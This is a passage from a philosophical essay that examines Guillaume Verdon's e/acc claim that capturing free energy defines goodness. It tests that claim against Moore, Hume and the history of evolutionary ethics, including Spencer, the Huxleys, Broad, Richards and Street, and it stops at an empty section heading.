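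The viewer thought this was unfair, but a commenter who had also watched the whole debate thought Leahy was right. If the paraphrase is accurate, the viewer has a point, because Verdon was explaining why people like friendship, which isn't a fallacy. But his explanation counts against Leahy's values only if we add that people should care about whatever caused their feelings to evolve, and that would be a mistake. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, yet parents who love an adopted child aren't confused about what love is for.

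Later, when Verdon said that e/acc was about maximizing free energy, Leahy asked whether its supporters should therefore want to collapse the false vacuum. Some physicists speculate that empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state. If so, it could drop to a lower one, releasing a vast amount of energy and destroying everything we know. The viewer called the question bad faith, but it seems a reasonable way to find out what Verdon values. He does have a good answer, which is that nobody would be left to capture the energy.

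Verdon made a more important concession elsewhere in the debate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who took detailed notes, writes in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* that Verdon briefly admitted that free energy and growth were not his only terminal values, the things he values for their own sake. If he has others, premise 5 needs the qualification that the process is good only as long as it doesn't sacrifice too much of whatever else he cares about.

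The Manifold interview gives some idea of what that is. Verdon wants many different groups to have powerful AI, because he thinks they would then have no incentive to fight a major war, and "many lives are saved". He calls this the most moral thing to do. For adapting humans to Mars, he would rather work out the necessary genetic changes in advance than let millions or billions of people be born there and "suffer and die" until a few turn out to be suited to the planet.

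"Saving lives and preventing suffering is good" is a bridge premise, and most people already accept it. Together with evidence about what causes wars, it could support Verdon's policy of spreading AI widely. But that argument would not use thermodynamics, and the premise does not support the claim that capturing more free energy is good in itself.

Some of Verdon's remarks are hard to reconcile with a reply he could make, that he mentions suffering only as a sign of danger and really cares about whether civilization persists. He imagines a world government that uses a single powerful AI to manipulate the population, and he tells Hsu that he "would rather die than let that outcome happen". One of his objections concerns persistence: such a society would stagnate, and an asteroid would eventually wipe it out. But he also objects that "it's no way to live". That objection would still apply if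 the regime became excellent at deflecting asteroids and lasted for a million years, even though it would then be a great success by the standard of persistence.

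## Moore's objection: is goodness a physical quantity?

Defining goodness as free energy capture avoids Hume's objection but runs into Moore's, the naturalistic fallacy.

People now use the name "naturalistic fallacy" for three different things. Moore used it for a kind of definition, in which someone notices that good things have a certain property, such as being pleasant, and concludes that "good" means having that property. Other writers, including Vidal, use it for the inference from "is" to "ought" that Hume questioned. In everyday argument, it usually refers to the assumption that whatever is natural is good. A doctor who leaves a cancer alone because bodies naturally decay is making that assumption.

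An appeal to nature can fail even when its definitions and logic are sound. "Everything natural is good, smallpox is natural, so smallpox is good" is a valid argument with a false first premise. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, deals with such appeals separately. He takes "natural" to mean either normal or necessary, and denies that being either is enough to make a thing good. Shakespeare's talent, for instance, was good but far from normal.

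### The open question argument

Moore's test for definitions comes from the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. Suppose someone proposes that "good" means having some property N. Then asking whether a thing with N is good would be asking whether a thing with N has N. Anyone who knew the words would already know the answer, as with "He's an unmarried man, but is he a bachelor?" But people who understand both "pleasant" and "good" still disagree about the answer to "It's pleasant, but is it good?", so Moore concludes that "good" does not mean "pleasant".

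Suppose "good" means "captures more free energy". A company floods a valley to build a hydroelectric dam, and the valley now captures more free energy than it did as farmland. A villager says, "I know it captures more energy, but is it better?" By that definition, she is asking whether a valley that captures more free energy captures more free energy, and an engineer could answer her by measuring the energy. She is obviously asking something else, and the engineer understands her question even if he thinks the dam is a great improvement. She could still ask it if the definition were more elaborate, such as "captures the most free energy over the next million years".

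Moore adds that such definitions would make moral disagreement impossible. If one person means "pleasant" by "good" and another means "desired", the second can't refute the first by proving that people desire things other than pleasure. He compares them to two people arguing about whether a triangle is a circle or a straight line, when each has defined "triangle" to suit himself.

Verdon believes he disagrees with effective altruists. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that both movements are "trying to do good" and are arguing about "which loss function we should use". (A loss function is the quantity that a machine learning system is trained to minimize.) His description of the dispute is sensible, but it doesn't fit the definition, because the two sides can argue about which quantity measures goodness only if they share some idea of goodness that doesn't come from either quantity.

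He could say that he is giving an old word a new technical meaning, as physicists did with "work". In physics, a porter who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it. This causes no trouble, because nobody concludes that the porter shouldn't be paid. If "good" became a technical term for capturing free energy, we would likewise need a new reason to care about what is good in that sense.

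Moore's argument is aimed at definitions of goodness, a narrower target than people often suppose. He accepts that all good things may also share some other property, just as all yellow things send out light of a certain kind, and he says that ethics aims to discover what such properties are. Verdon can therefore claim that capturing more free energy is always good, but he has to defend this as a claim about what is good and can't treat it as true by definition.

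### Did Moore assume what he had to prove?

The American philosopher William Frankena argued in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939) that Moore's accusation begs the question. To accuse someone of confusing goodness with pleasure is to assume that they are two things, which a hedonist who defines "good" as "pleasant" denies. Moore can call the definition a fallacy after he has shown that it is false, but he can't use the accusation to show it. Frankena also thought that the supposed mistake had no special connection with nature or ethics. According to Wikipedia's *Definist fallacy*, he therefore renamed it the definist fallacy, meaning the mistake of defining one property in terms of another.

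A correct definition can still seem open to question, so Moore can't use the open question as proof that a definition is wrong. For example, a child who can pick out circles without a mistake might still wonder whether a circle is the set of all points on a flat surface that are the same distance from a centre. If such doubt were enough to refute a definition, only definitions that taught us nothing could be correct.

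So the villager's question is fairly strong evidence against the energy definition, though not proof. The child stops wondering once someone explains the definition with a pencil and string, whereas physicists who know exactly what free energy is can still ask whether capturing more of it is good.

In *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, which shares its title with Frankena's essay, Prior argued that Moore had shown some naturalists to be inconsistent but had not disproved naturalism, the view that goodness is a natural property. These naturalists define "good" as N and then present "N is good" as an important truth, although by their own definition it means only that N is N. A naturalist who accepted that the statement was trivial would be consistent, but would have nothing to recommend. Verdon wants to recommend something, so he would do better to drop the definition.

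### Water and H₂O

In the 1980s the American philosophers Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and Peter Railton developed a kind of naturalism in which goodness can be a natural property even if "good" doesn't mean the same as any natural description. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone had heard of hydrogen. In 1770 "Is water a compound of two gases?" was an open question, and someone who answered no had not misunderstood the word. Water is H₂O even though "water" doesn't mean "H₂O". Moore's test can show that two expressions differ in meaning, but not whether they refer to different things.

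Synthetic moral naturalism holds that goodness is a natural property and that we have to discover which one by investigation, as we discovered that water is H₂O. Sturgeon argued that moral facts can explain events as other facts do, as when Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, proposed that what is good for a person depends on what he would want for himself if he were fully informed. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew, he would want himself to have clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

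A defender of e/acc can use the general strategy by admitting that "good" doesn't mean "captures free energy" but arguing that scientists will find that being good and capturing free energy are the same property. This is the best answer to Moore available to a thermodynamic account of value. It requires a way to determine which property "good" refers to, and Boyd supplied one.

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, quote and explain Boyd's test. A word refers to a property if causal connections between the two tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of the property. Boyd's examples of such connections include people recognizing clear cases, passing on roughly correct beliefs, and deferring to experts on difficult cases. H₂O easily passes the test for the word "water". Children learn to recognize it from taps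 and rain, parents teach them that it puts out fires, and a chemist can tell us whether the liquid in an unlabelled bottle is water. Horgan and Timmons describe a property that passes the test as causally regulating the use of the word.

Free energy capture does badly on all these points. Children learn "good" from examples of kindness, sharing and telling the truth, few of which involve noticeably more energy than the alternatives. The moral beliefs that parents pass on, such as that stealing is wrong, are not even roughly true of free energy capture, since a stolen generator can produce as much power as a purchased one. People also don't turn to experts on energy, such as power engineers, to learn whether it was right to break a promise.

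People don't correct their use of "good" to match energy capture, which counts against the claim that goodness is energy capture. When a family insulates its house and burns half as much gas, they call this an improvement, and they still do after the meter shows how much less they use. The fact that early speakers knew nothing about free energy doesn't count against the claim, because people also talked about water before they knew about hydrogen.

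Food, warmth and hospitals all depend on free energy, but that doesn't show that free energy indirectly regulates how people use the word "good". Everything good that people do also depends on oxygen, and "good" doesn't refer to oxygen. Prisons and artillery need free energy too, so needing it doesn't distinguish good things from other things.

Boyd and his allies proposed more plausible candidates. David Brink, another defender of the view, suggested whatever contributes to human survival and flourishing, including people's needs, wants and distinctive capacities. *Anticonsequentialism and Transcendence* (Adams, 2003) discusses Boyd's candidate, a cluster of causally linked properties that tend to sustain one another. Friendship, for example, makes cooperation easier, and cooperation helps friendships last. Brink's list includes survival, so persistence would have some place in a theory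 like his. However, it would be one human need among others, and Verdon wanted physics to replace a standard centred on humans.

### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons think Boyd's test is wrong even for these better candidates. They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H₂O" and a local says "Water is not H₂O", both are right, because they are talking about different liquids.

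On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to praise, to advise and to decide what to do. But suppose the consequences of actions regulate these words on Earth, while certain strict duties regulate them on Moral Twin Earth. A visitor from Earth says it is right to break a promise when this would help more people, and a local says it is wrong. By Boyd's test, as Horgan and Timmons understand it, the two are referring to different properties and can both be right. They would be like people from two countries who seem to disagree about whether "the president" is a crook, but mean different presidents. Yet it seems obvious that the visitor and the local do disagree, and they can't both get their way about the promise. Horgan and Timmons conclude that "good" doesn't work like "water", and that a realist who says it does ends up a relativist.

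For an e/acc version, imagine a planet where free energy capture does regulate the word "good". Its people close a hospital to send its electricity to a solar panel factory, and they call this good. A visitor calls it bad. By the causal test, each would be right about a different property. But they disagree about whether to close the hospital, and explaining how the locals learned their word wouldn't settle that. So even if Verdon persuaded everyone to use "good" for energy capture, this wouldn't show that energy capture was good. The causal test would also give each planet its own standard, an odd result for someone who turned to physics for one that applies to every kind of being.

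Philosophers still dispute the argument. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, rejects the new moral realism but doesn't think Horgan and Timmons have refuted it. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that our intuitions about such remote cases are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended those intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd was never open to the objection, because his theory also puts an epistemic condition on reference. On Boyd's theory, a word refers to a property only if the property causes people to use the word and the causes also tend to make their beliefs about the property approximately true.

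Whichever side of this dispute is right, a defender of e/acc would need something other than a causal test to support the comparison with water. If Horgan and Timmons are right, a causal test can't show that goodness is free energy capture. If Väyrynen is right, the test survives, but it includes the condition that free energy capture doesn't meet on Earth.

### Pain as an estimate of survival

Verdon has another argument that doesn't depend on the word "good". He told Manifold in 2026 that pleasure and pain are a "gradient of your estimator of persistence", meaning that they register whether your chances of lasting are rising or falling. A break-up hurts, he thinks, because it makes you less likely to pass on your genes or your ideas. He wants to measure persistence directly because this estimate is noisy (it varies at random) and biased (it errs in a consistent direction).

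In some cases this is good advice. A driver whose fuel gauge sticks should stop relying on it and look in the tank, because the driver wants fuel and doesn't care where the needle points. But people do care about being in pain, and many would care even if the pain carried no information.

The two differ in the case of anaesthesia. Pain during an operation would be a false alarm, since the surgeon is cutting the patient to help her, so Verdon can say that the anaesthetist is right to prevent the pain. But suppose the operation would be just as successful without an anaesthetic, and the anaesthetic adds a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If only persistence mattered, the patient ought to refuse it. Almost everyone would accept it, and they wouldn't be misjudging the risk.

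A woman dying of bone cancer is a harder case for Verdon, because her pain accurately indicates that her body is failing. No treatment will save her, so the information is useless, and morphine will not help her persist. Morphine is still worth having, which must be because her pain is bad in itself.

Contraception raises the same problem for pleasure. Sex presumably became pleasurable because animals that enjoyed it left more descendants. A couple who use contraception keep the pleasure but prevent the result that explains why it evolved. They don't want a child, so they lose nothing they wanted, unlike a driver who bends the needle of his fuel gauge to "full" and gets stranded in the desert. Yet if the evolutionary function of a feeling settled what was worth wanting, the couple would be making the same kind of mistake as the driver.

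Another problem is what these feelings estimate. As Verdon's own example allows, a break-up may leave a person safer and likely to live longer. If natural selection shaped the pain of losing a partner to track anything, it was reproductive success in the conditions our ancestors lived in. That is different from the survival of the person in pain, and very different from the survival of civilization. Someone who pursued what the pain evolved to track would try to have as many children as possible, which Verdon does not recommend.

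The facts about evolution are compatible with the opposite view of what matters. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, writes on HedWeb that preventing experiences worse than neutral is all that matters ethically. He too thinks that natural selection produced pleasure and pain, and that it merely "stumbled on" them (HedWeb, 2026). He discusses Jo Cameron, a woman whose mutations leave her almost free of pain and anxiety, and wants prospective parents to be able to choose genomes that carry less suffering. Verdon could fairly answer that people who feel no pain often injure themselves without noticing, but this is a reason to keep some warning system and doesn't show that the warning has to be painful.

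Verdon is more convincing when he says that pleasure can't be the only thing that matters. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that maximizing it leads to "spurious minima", meaning outcomes that score well on a loss function but aren't what anyone was looking for. One of his examples is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. Most people would refuse a lifetime of that, but few would refuse because it captures too little energy. They would refuse because they want friends, or to finish a book, or to know what is going on in the world. Lonnie's craving for milk misled him too, and Railton could explain why without mentioning evolution, by asking what Lonnie would want if he knew more. Persistence doesn't match what people want much better than pleasure does, since hardly anyone would choose sixty more years in a coma over thirty awake.

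His other example is concern about the pain of farmed shrimp, which he says is "not that productive". The example begs the question. If pain matters in itself and shrimp can feel it, reducing their pain is a real gain. Someone would think the gain spurious only if they had already decided to measure value by something else.

### Which one is the proxy?

A proxy is something we measure or pursue because it tends to accompany what we really want. Verdon thinks pleasure is a proxy for persistence. A commenter on a web forum popular with rationalists suggested that e/acc has made the mistake Verdon attributes to its opponents, and described how this could happen. People begin with likes and dislikes they can't fully explain. They notice that the things they like tend to go with some quantity that is easier to judge, so they start judging by that quantity. Eventually they forget why they adopted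 it and treat it as the goal. They then push it so far that it no longer goes with what they liked. When the two conflict, they choose the quantity and belittle their original likes.

The commenter compares this to inner misalignment, an AI safety term for when a system learns to pursue something other than the goal its designers trained it for. The account is a guess about psychology, and the commenter offers no evidence that anyone in e/acc went through these stages. Even if true, it wouldn't prove that energy capture lacks value, since people sometimes begin to care about a thing for poor reasons and later find better ones. But it does explain how someone could start by observing that rich countries use a lot of energy and end up treating human happiness as a distraction.

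The commenter also expects committed accelerationists to reverse the story. They could say that increasing entropy was the universe's goal all along, and that humans became misaligned when they developed desires for love, friendship and survival in their present form. The reversed story is weaker because a proxy has to stand in for something that somebody wanted, and nobody adopted love to keep track of entropy. People could come to use joules as a proxy for warmth, food and safety because they wanted those things before they counted joules.

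Verdon himself has described the relationship as the commenter does. Comparing e/acc with effective altruism on the podcast, he said that both want to "ensure humanity flourishes, and gets to grow" and that they "just have different loss functions". If that is the shared aim, energy capture is one way to measure progress towards it, and he has a reason to put people's welfare first when capturing more energy would leave them worse off.

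## What the dispute over evolutionary ethics showed

When Herbert Spencer tried to base ethics on evolution in 1879, he had to choose between a natural process and human welfare. His attempt and the century of argument that followed are the closest precedent for basing ethics on thermodynamics.

### Spencer's ranking of conduct

In *The Data of Ethics*, Spencer defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends and ranked living things by how well they make the adjustment. A single-celled creature swims at random and usually starves or gets eaten within hours. A cod has to spawn a million eggs for two of its young to live long enough to spawn. An elephant finds food at a distance, warns its herd of danger and sweeps flies off its back with a branch.

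Better-adjusted conduct usually makes for a longer life, but Spencer didn't think length alone was enough to measure life by, because an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while doing far less. He multiplied life's length by its "breadth", meaning how much activity it contains. Verdon similarly proposes asking how much energy a life form uses and how long it lasts.

Spencer ranked ruthless competition below the most evolved conduct, despite his reputation. A hawk feeds its chicks by killing small birds, so there is less life in total than there might be. The most evolved conduct lets everyone succeed at once and includes helping others, which Spencer thought possible only in permanently peaceful societies. He then looked at how people use the word "good". A good knife cuts, a good mother meets her children's needs, and a good man helps the sick and defends people in danger. He concluded that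 "good" is our name for conduct that is relatively more evolved.

Spencer added that conduct that prolongs life is good only if life is worth living, so someone who thinks life brings more misery than happiness should regard evolution as a mistake. He believed that optimists and pessimists both judge life by whether it contains more pleasant feeling than unpleasant. He asked whether we would still count theft as a crime if having his pocket picked filled a man with joy and improved his prospects. He compared people who value good conduct for its own sake to a miser who has forgotten that money is for buying things.

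Verdon treats pleasure as a signal of persistence, whereas Spencer believed that longer and fuller lives are worth having only because they are pleasant. They disagree about whether pleasure is the means or the end, and the history of life fits both views.

Moore criticized Spencer in "Naturalistic Ethics," the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Spencer claimed to have shown that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative, but he had argued only that such conduct is more evolved. Moore allowed that more evolved conduct might also be better, but objected that Spencer offered no proof and didn't seem to notice that he needed one, probably because he half assumed that "better" and "more evolved" meant the same thing. Moore didn't insist that this was Spencer's settled view, since Spencer's condition about pleasure contradicts it.

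Spencer thought that more evolved conduct is better if it produces more life and the life is worth living. Suppose one society has 1,000 people who each have ten units of net happiness, after subtracting their misery, and another has 5,000 people who each have one. The second meets both of Spencer's conditions, since it contains more life and all of it is worth living, but it contains half as much net happiness. If pleasure is the only thing good in itself, the first society is better. Moore concluded that Spencer hadn't decided whether more life has some value of its own. Someone who says that capturing more energy is good as long as people flourish must likewise decide whether extra energy has any value when it adds nothing to their flourishing.

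### Two Huxleys

In 1893 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, gave a lecture at Oxford called "Evolution and Ethics". He expected science to explain how moral feelings evolved. But immoral feelings evolved too, he argued, and "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist", so an appeal to nature supports both equally.

Huxley blamed part of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Cunning and ferocity helped early humans win the struggle for existence, but civilized societies now punish people for acting on them. Huxley called the struggle the "cosmic process" and said that society makes moral progress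 by combating it. He argued that people should try to make as many others as possible fit to survive, instead of leaving the weak to die.

This surprised people, coming from Huxley. Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, thought it had the air of a recantation. Another obvious objection was that people and their morals are part of the cosmos, so they can't stand outside it and fight it. Huxley conceded in a note to the lecture that they are part of it, but he compared morality to the governor on a steam engine, which is part of the engine and still limits its speed.

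The American philosopher John Dewey took the lecture as his starting point in *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that fitness has to be judged by present conditions, which for human beings include society with its laws and ideals. In a decent society a thief is badly adapted, so the fittest people and the best people may be the same. This is true of some societies, but in a police state informers do well, and we can't tell which kind a society is by asking who prospers in it.

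Huxley's view would be no better than Spencer's if it meant that people should always do the opposite of what nature inclines them to do. Such a rule would still derive values from nature, and it would forbid feeding a hungry baby, which is both natural and right.

In 1943 Huxley's grandson Julian, also a biologist, gave a lecture in the same series and tried to reconcile evolution with ethics. He knew that most lines of descent stagnate or die out, but he defined progress as evolution in one direction, toward organisms with greater control over their surroundings and greater independence from them. It had led to human beings, who value some experiences for their own sake. He concluded that it is right to realize new possibilities of this kind, to respect individuals and to organize society so that the process can continue.

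C. D. Broad, a philosopher at Cambridge, replied to Julian Huxley in 1944 that facts about evolution can help us find the means to a good result but can't tell us which results are good. Evolution has gone in many directions, including the one that produced the tapeworm, an intestinal parasite that has lost its digestive tract. Huxley had to judge that the human direction was good before he could call it progress, and he based that judgment on values he already held.

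### Broad's four propositions

Broad had worked out this objection two years earlier in a discussion of another biologist, C. H. Waddington. A review of Waddington's book *Science and Ethics* quotes the scientist J. D. Bernal's summary that he defined objective good as "the direction of Evolution". Broad (1942), in *The Relations between Science and Ethics*, took the theory apart into four propositions:

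1. Relations between people in society have changed over history, mostly in one direction.
2. These changes have one main cause.
3. That cause is people's ethical beliefs, feelings and practices.
4. An ethical belief is correct if it helps to keep the change going in the same direction, or stops it from turning aside or going back.

Only the fourth claim is about ethics, and it doesn't follow from the first three, which are about history and psychology. Broad added that it isn't self-evident and that no observation or experiment could confirm it.

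He also asked how anyone could discover that furthering the trend is what makes things good. We would have to find cases in which something was good and also furthered the trend, and then generalize from them. That requires us to recognize goodness in some cases without consulting the trend. The same applies to someone who says we have learned from history that futures with more energy are better. They must have judged some past changes to be good without measuring energy use. This is a legitimate way to reach a generalization, but the judgements are then the evidence for it. If people in a later case use more energy and live worse, we have to revise or abandon the generalization.

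Broad avoided the word "evolution" when he stated the theory, because he thought it had "a half-ethical flavour" and suggested improvement. He wrote instead about a persistent direction of change. We can do the same with the Kardashev scale. "Humanity ought to climb the Kardashev scale" sounds inspiring, but if we reword it as "humanity ought to use more power", readers are likely to ask what the power is for.

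Broad doubted that the fourth proposition would be much use even if it were true. His example was a man with a limited income who can either pension off his old nurse or give his gifted son a better education. Broad thought the man would learn nothing relevant by studying the direction of social change throughout human history. Waddington answered that every moral standard is hard to apply to particular cases. Broad replied that some are much harder than others, since a person who wants to produce the most happiness could at least compare what the money would do for the nurse with what it would do for the boy. A standard based on free energy would be more definite than Waddington's, because someone could try to estimate the joules. But the estimate would leave out how much the man owes to his nurse and how much the boy wants to learn.

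### Richards's argument and the replies

In 1986 Robert Richards, an American historian of science, defended evolutionary ethics in the journal *Biology and Philosophy*. He didn't claim that whatever evolves is good. His argument starts from a particular thing that he thought evolution had done to human beings, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has given human beings a disposition to act for the good of their community.
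2. Acting for the good of the community is what people mean by acting morally.
3. When conditions are set up to produce a result, we can say that the result ought to occur. Once lightning has struck, for example, there ought to be thunder.
4. Therefore, human beings ought to act for the good of their community.

Biologists could test the first premise, and some would dispute it. The third uses "ought" as a forecast, as the train passenger did. Richards knew that Moore had never objected to this kind of "ought", and he relied on the second premise to make it a moral one. However, that premise only makes it a forecast about moral behaviour. The argument gives us a reason to be surprised by the people who have little or no concern for others, but it doesn't show that they have a duty.

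The journal printed replies by several philosophers, including Alan Gewirth, William Hughes, Laurence Thomas and Roger Trigg. Gewirth raised what he called the problem of specificity. People hold opposed moral views, and a theory of ethics should explain why one view is right rather than the other. The principle "Act for the good of the community" doesn't explain this. A villager deciding whether to hide refugees needs to know whether they belong to the community, and selection has left people with impulses both to help strangers and to drive them out.

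Human beings presumably evolved to be aggressive too, so we could put aggression into the first premise and conclude that people ought to be aggressive. Richards can fairly reply that aggression isn't what people mean by morality, but this reply shows that the second premise determines which evolved dispositions we should act on, and that premise doesn't come from biology.

Richards (1986) answered his critics by comparing morality with logic. Humans have evolved to follow certain rules when they reason. One rule takes us from "If it rained, the grass is wet" and "It rained" to "The grass is wet". Another takes us from "This act enhances the community good" to "I ought to do it". Someone who sees a child drowning and concludes that she ought to try to save him is following the second rule, so Richards thought she commits no fallacy.

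This is clever, because people don't normally list the rules of logic among their premises. If he is right, we could do without a bridge premise. But we don't trust a rule of reasoning just because we evolved to use it. After a roulette wheel has come up red five times, many people feel sure that black is due, and that mistaken habit may have evolved too. The rule about the wet grass is different because it can never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever our ancestors were like. We can defend the rule about the community by saying that it saves children from drowning. That is an excellent defence, but it relies on the value of the children's lives and would work just as well if we had learned the rule from a book.

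### Kitcher's four projects

Much of the modern dispute began with the biologist E. O. Wilson, who helped to found sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes his suggestion that it was time for biologists to take over ethics from philosophers. The philosopher Philip Kitcher replied in "Four Ways of 'Biologicizing' Ethics" that such a takeover could mean four different things. Each has a counterpart in thermodynamics.

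| Project | Example from evolution | Counterpart in thermodynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how people came to make moral judgements | Parents who cared for their children left more descendants | Driven matter gave rise to organisms, and some of them came to make moral judgements |
| Supply facts to people who already have moral principles | Children of close relatives have a higher risk of inherited disease | Computers turn all the energy they use into heat |
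| Explain what kind of thing morality is | Morality is a useful illusion | Suffering isn't objective, because it isn't a quantity in physics |
| Derive new basic principles | People ought to preserve the human gene pool | People ought to capture more free energy |

Kitcher accepted the first two projects and thought Wilson had used their respectability to promote the other two. Even the first project has limits. Ayala (2009), in *What the Biological Sciences Can and Cannot Contribute to Ethics*, distinguishes the capacity to judge actions right or wrong from the norms people accept. Evolution might explain why all human societies have morals without explaining why one permits slavery and another forbids it.

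For the third project, Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, quotes his 1985 statement with Wilson that ethics is "an illusion put in place by natural selection to make us good cooperators". This view makes the fourth project hard to carry out, because a duty to preserve the gene pool would be an illusion too. Verdon has a similar difficulty. Neither suffering nor "good" appears in the equations of physics, so if that is a reason to dismiss suffering, it is also a reason to dismiss the claim that capturing free energy is good.

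Kitcher tested the principle that preserving the gene pool comes before everything else. He imagined that the human race will die out unless one particular man and woman have a child, and that one of them refuses. Under the principle, the other would have a duty to use force. Nearly everyone would give up the principle rather than accept this. The example is just as awkward for someone who thinks that persistence is the basic standard of value.

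### Street's dilemma

In 2006 the American philosopher Sharon Street used evolution to attack moral realism, by which she meant the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. She argued that natural selection has strongly influenced what we value. For instance, we think we have more reason to help our own children than to help strangers. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, and if we had evolved to live as lions do, we might have different convictions about children.

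A realist has to say how this influence is related to the truth about what is valuable, and Street thought both possible answers were bad. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched the truth. She compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course.

The realist can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. That is plausible for beliefs about cliffs, because people who wrongly believe there is no cliff ahead tend to fall. Moral beliefs seem to work differently. A woman who believes she ought to feed her baby will feed it, and the baby will live, whether or not her belief is true. We can explain why the belief spread without supposing anyone perceived a moral truth, so Street thought the second answer was bad science. She concluded that realism is false and that what is valuable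 depends on what we value.

Street's dilemma applies to Verdon's standard of persistence as well as to the feelings about pain that he wants people to distrust. Street explains why we might have those feelings even if they were no guide to an independent standard. But if selection made us value anything, it would be survival. Creatures that cared about lasting and spreading would have left more descendants than creatures that didn't, whether or not lasting and spreading were worthwhile. A person who distrusts feelings about pain because evolution produced them, but trusts persistence as an objective standard, is applying the argument to only one of them.

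The Israeli philosopher David Enoch offered realists a reply in 2010. He argued that if survival is at least somewhat good, then selection pushed our ancestors towards roughly true beliefs by pushing them towards beliefs that helped them survive, so the rough accuracy of those beliefs is not a coincidence. This reply suits Verdon very well, but it assumes that survival is good, so it can't convince someone who doubts that. It also defends many evolved beliefs at once. If our belief in the value of survival is trustworthy, then so, probably, are our beliefs that parents should look after their children and that agony is bad.

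Verdon could also give up realism, as Street did. In that case, people who care about friendship and freedom from pain aren't mistaken about value, and physics doesn't provide a higher standard for correcting them.

### Stars and rust

Evolution has a connection with human values that thermodynamics lacks. Natural selection shaped human motives, so a biologist can explain why we love our children and resent people who cheat us. Even if such explanations don't justify the motives, they are about things that matter to us. The second law of thermodynamics applies equally to stars and rust. A passer-by who dives in to save a drowning child raises the total entropy of the universe, and so does one who walks on.

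So e/acc can't borrow Richards's argument. He could at least point to a widespread habit of going from "This would help the community" to "I ought to do it". Few people have ever drawn that conclusion from "This would capture more free energy", and those who do are usually already familiar with Verdon's writing.

Biologists can also say that an organ has failed. Hearts exist because they kept our ancestors' blood moving, so a heart that doesn't pump is defective. Broad suspected that Waddington was relying on this idea of function, and warned that it might already contain a judgement about purpose or value. Thermodynamics doesn't even provide an idea of function. A massive star that burns out after a few million years isn't defective, and neither is a steel spoon that never rusts.

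Verdon and bayeslord would reply that natural selection is a case of dissipative adaptation, so physics explains whatever biology explains. If they are right, thermodynamics is connected to our motives through evolution. But then a thermodynamic account of value faces the same objections as evolutionary ethics, and adding that physics gave rise to selection doesn't answer them.

*Evolution to Autonomy* offers another way to resist the objections. It argues that the gap between fact and value comes from Newton's view of nature, which influenced Hume, and that relativity, quantum theory and the study of complex systems have since overturned that view. E/acc draws on this kind of newer science. However, the modern version of Hume's law doesn't depend on Newton. Even if both of Russell's imagined worlds were full of self-organizing matter, the people in them could still have different duties.

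Thermodynamics should appeal more than evolution to someone who wants a standard for every kind of being, because the second law holds everywhere, whereas what counts as fit changes with the climate, as Huxley's lichens show. But the second law can't help people choose between two acts, because both are certain to obey it. Huxley could at least say that the thief was following one part of his nature and the philanthropist another.

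## The reply that selection decides which values last

Verdon answers Hume by appealing to competition between cultures. In the Twitter thread where he equated "ought" with "probable", he admitted to "purposefully misconstruing the two definitions" but added that selection would make them converge. He argued that people decide what they ought to do by their values, which they take from their culture. Cultures compete, and he expects the values that survive to be those that help their holders grow. He considers this competition a by-product of dissipative adaptation.

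In steps, the argument is:

1. What people believe they ought to do depends on their values.
2. People get their values from their culture.
3. Cultures compete, and values spread when they help the people who hold them to grow in numbers and wealth.
4. This competition is a case of dissipative adaptation, so thermodynamics drives it.
5. In the long run, the values that remain will be those that favour growth.
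6. Therefore, people ought to favour growth.

The thread stops at step 5. Verdon needs step 6 to answer Hume, because everything before it is a description or a forecast.

### A theatre where everyone likes the plays

Verdon calls the mechanism a "post-selection effect". Physicists post-select when they run an experiment many times and keep only the runs that ended in a particular way. If a theatre director dismisses every actor who dislikes his plays, the whole cast will admire them after a few years, but an outsider couldn't find out whether the plays were any good by asking the actors. In the same way, if only people who approve of growth are left, their opinion of what ought to happen will match what was probable, as Verdon says, but only because everyone who disagreed has gone.

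Some of the earlier steps are doubtful too. People don't simply absorb their values from their culture. Many campaigners against slavery, for example, had grown up in societies that accepted it.

Step 3 confuses the success of an idea with the success of the people who hold it. An idea spreads when people copy it, and they may copy it even when it disadvantages them. Christian monks have taken vows of celibacy for some seventeen centuries. They have no children and recruit new members from outside, so the ideal has lasted without making its followers more numerous. A value survives only if people keep adopting it, and growth is just one way that can happen.

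Values can also succeed for a while and then fail. A fishing village that catches twice as much as its neighbours can buy their boats, but it fails once the fish run out. Off Newfoundland, cod supported fishing communities for nearly five centuries. Then bigger ships took far more, and the catch peaked in 1968. Anyone judging by success that year would have backed the bigger ships, but the stock later collapsed, and the Canadian government closed the fishery in 1992.

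### "Accelerate or die"

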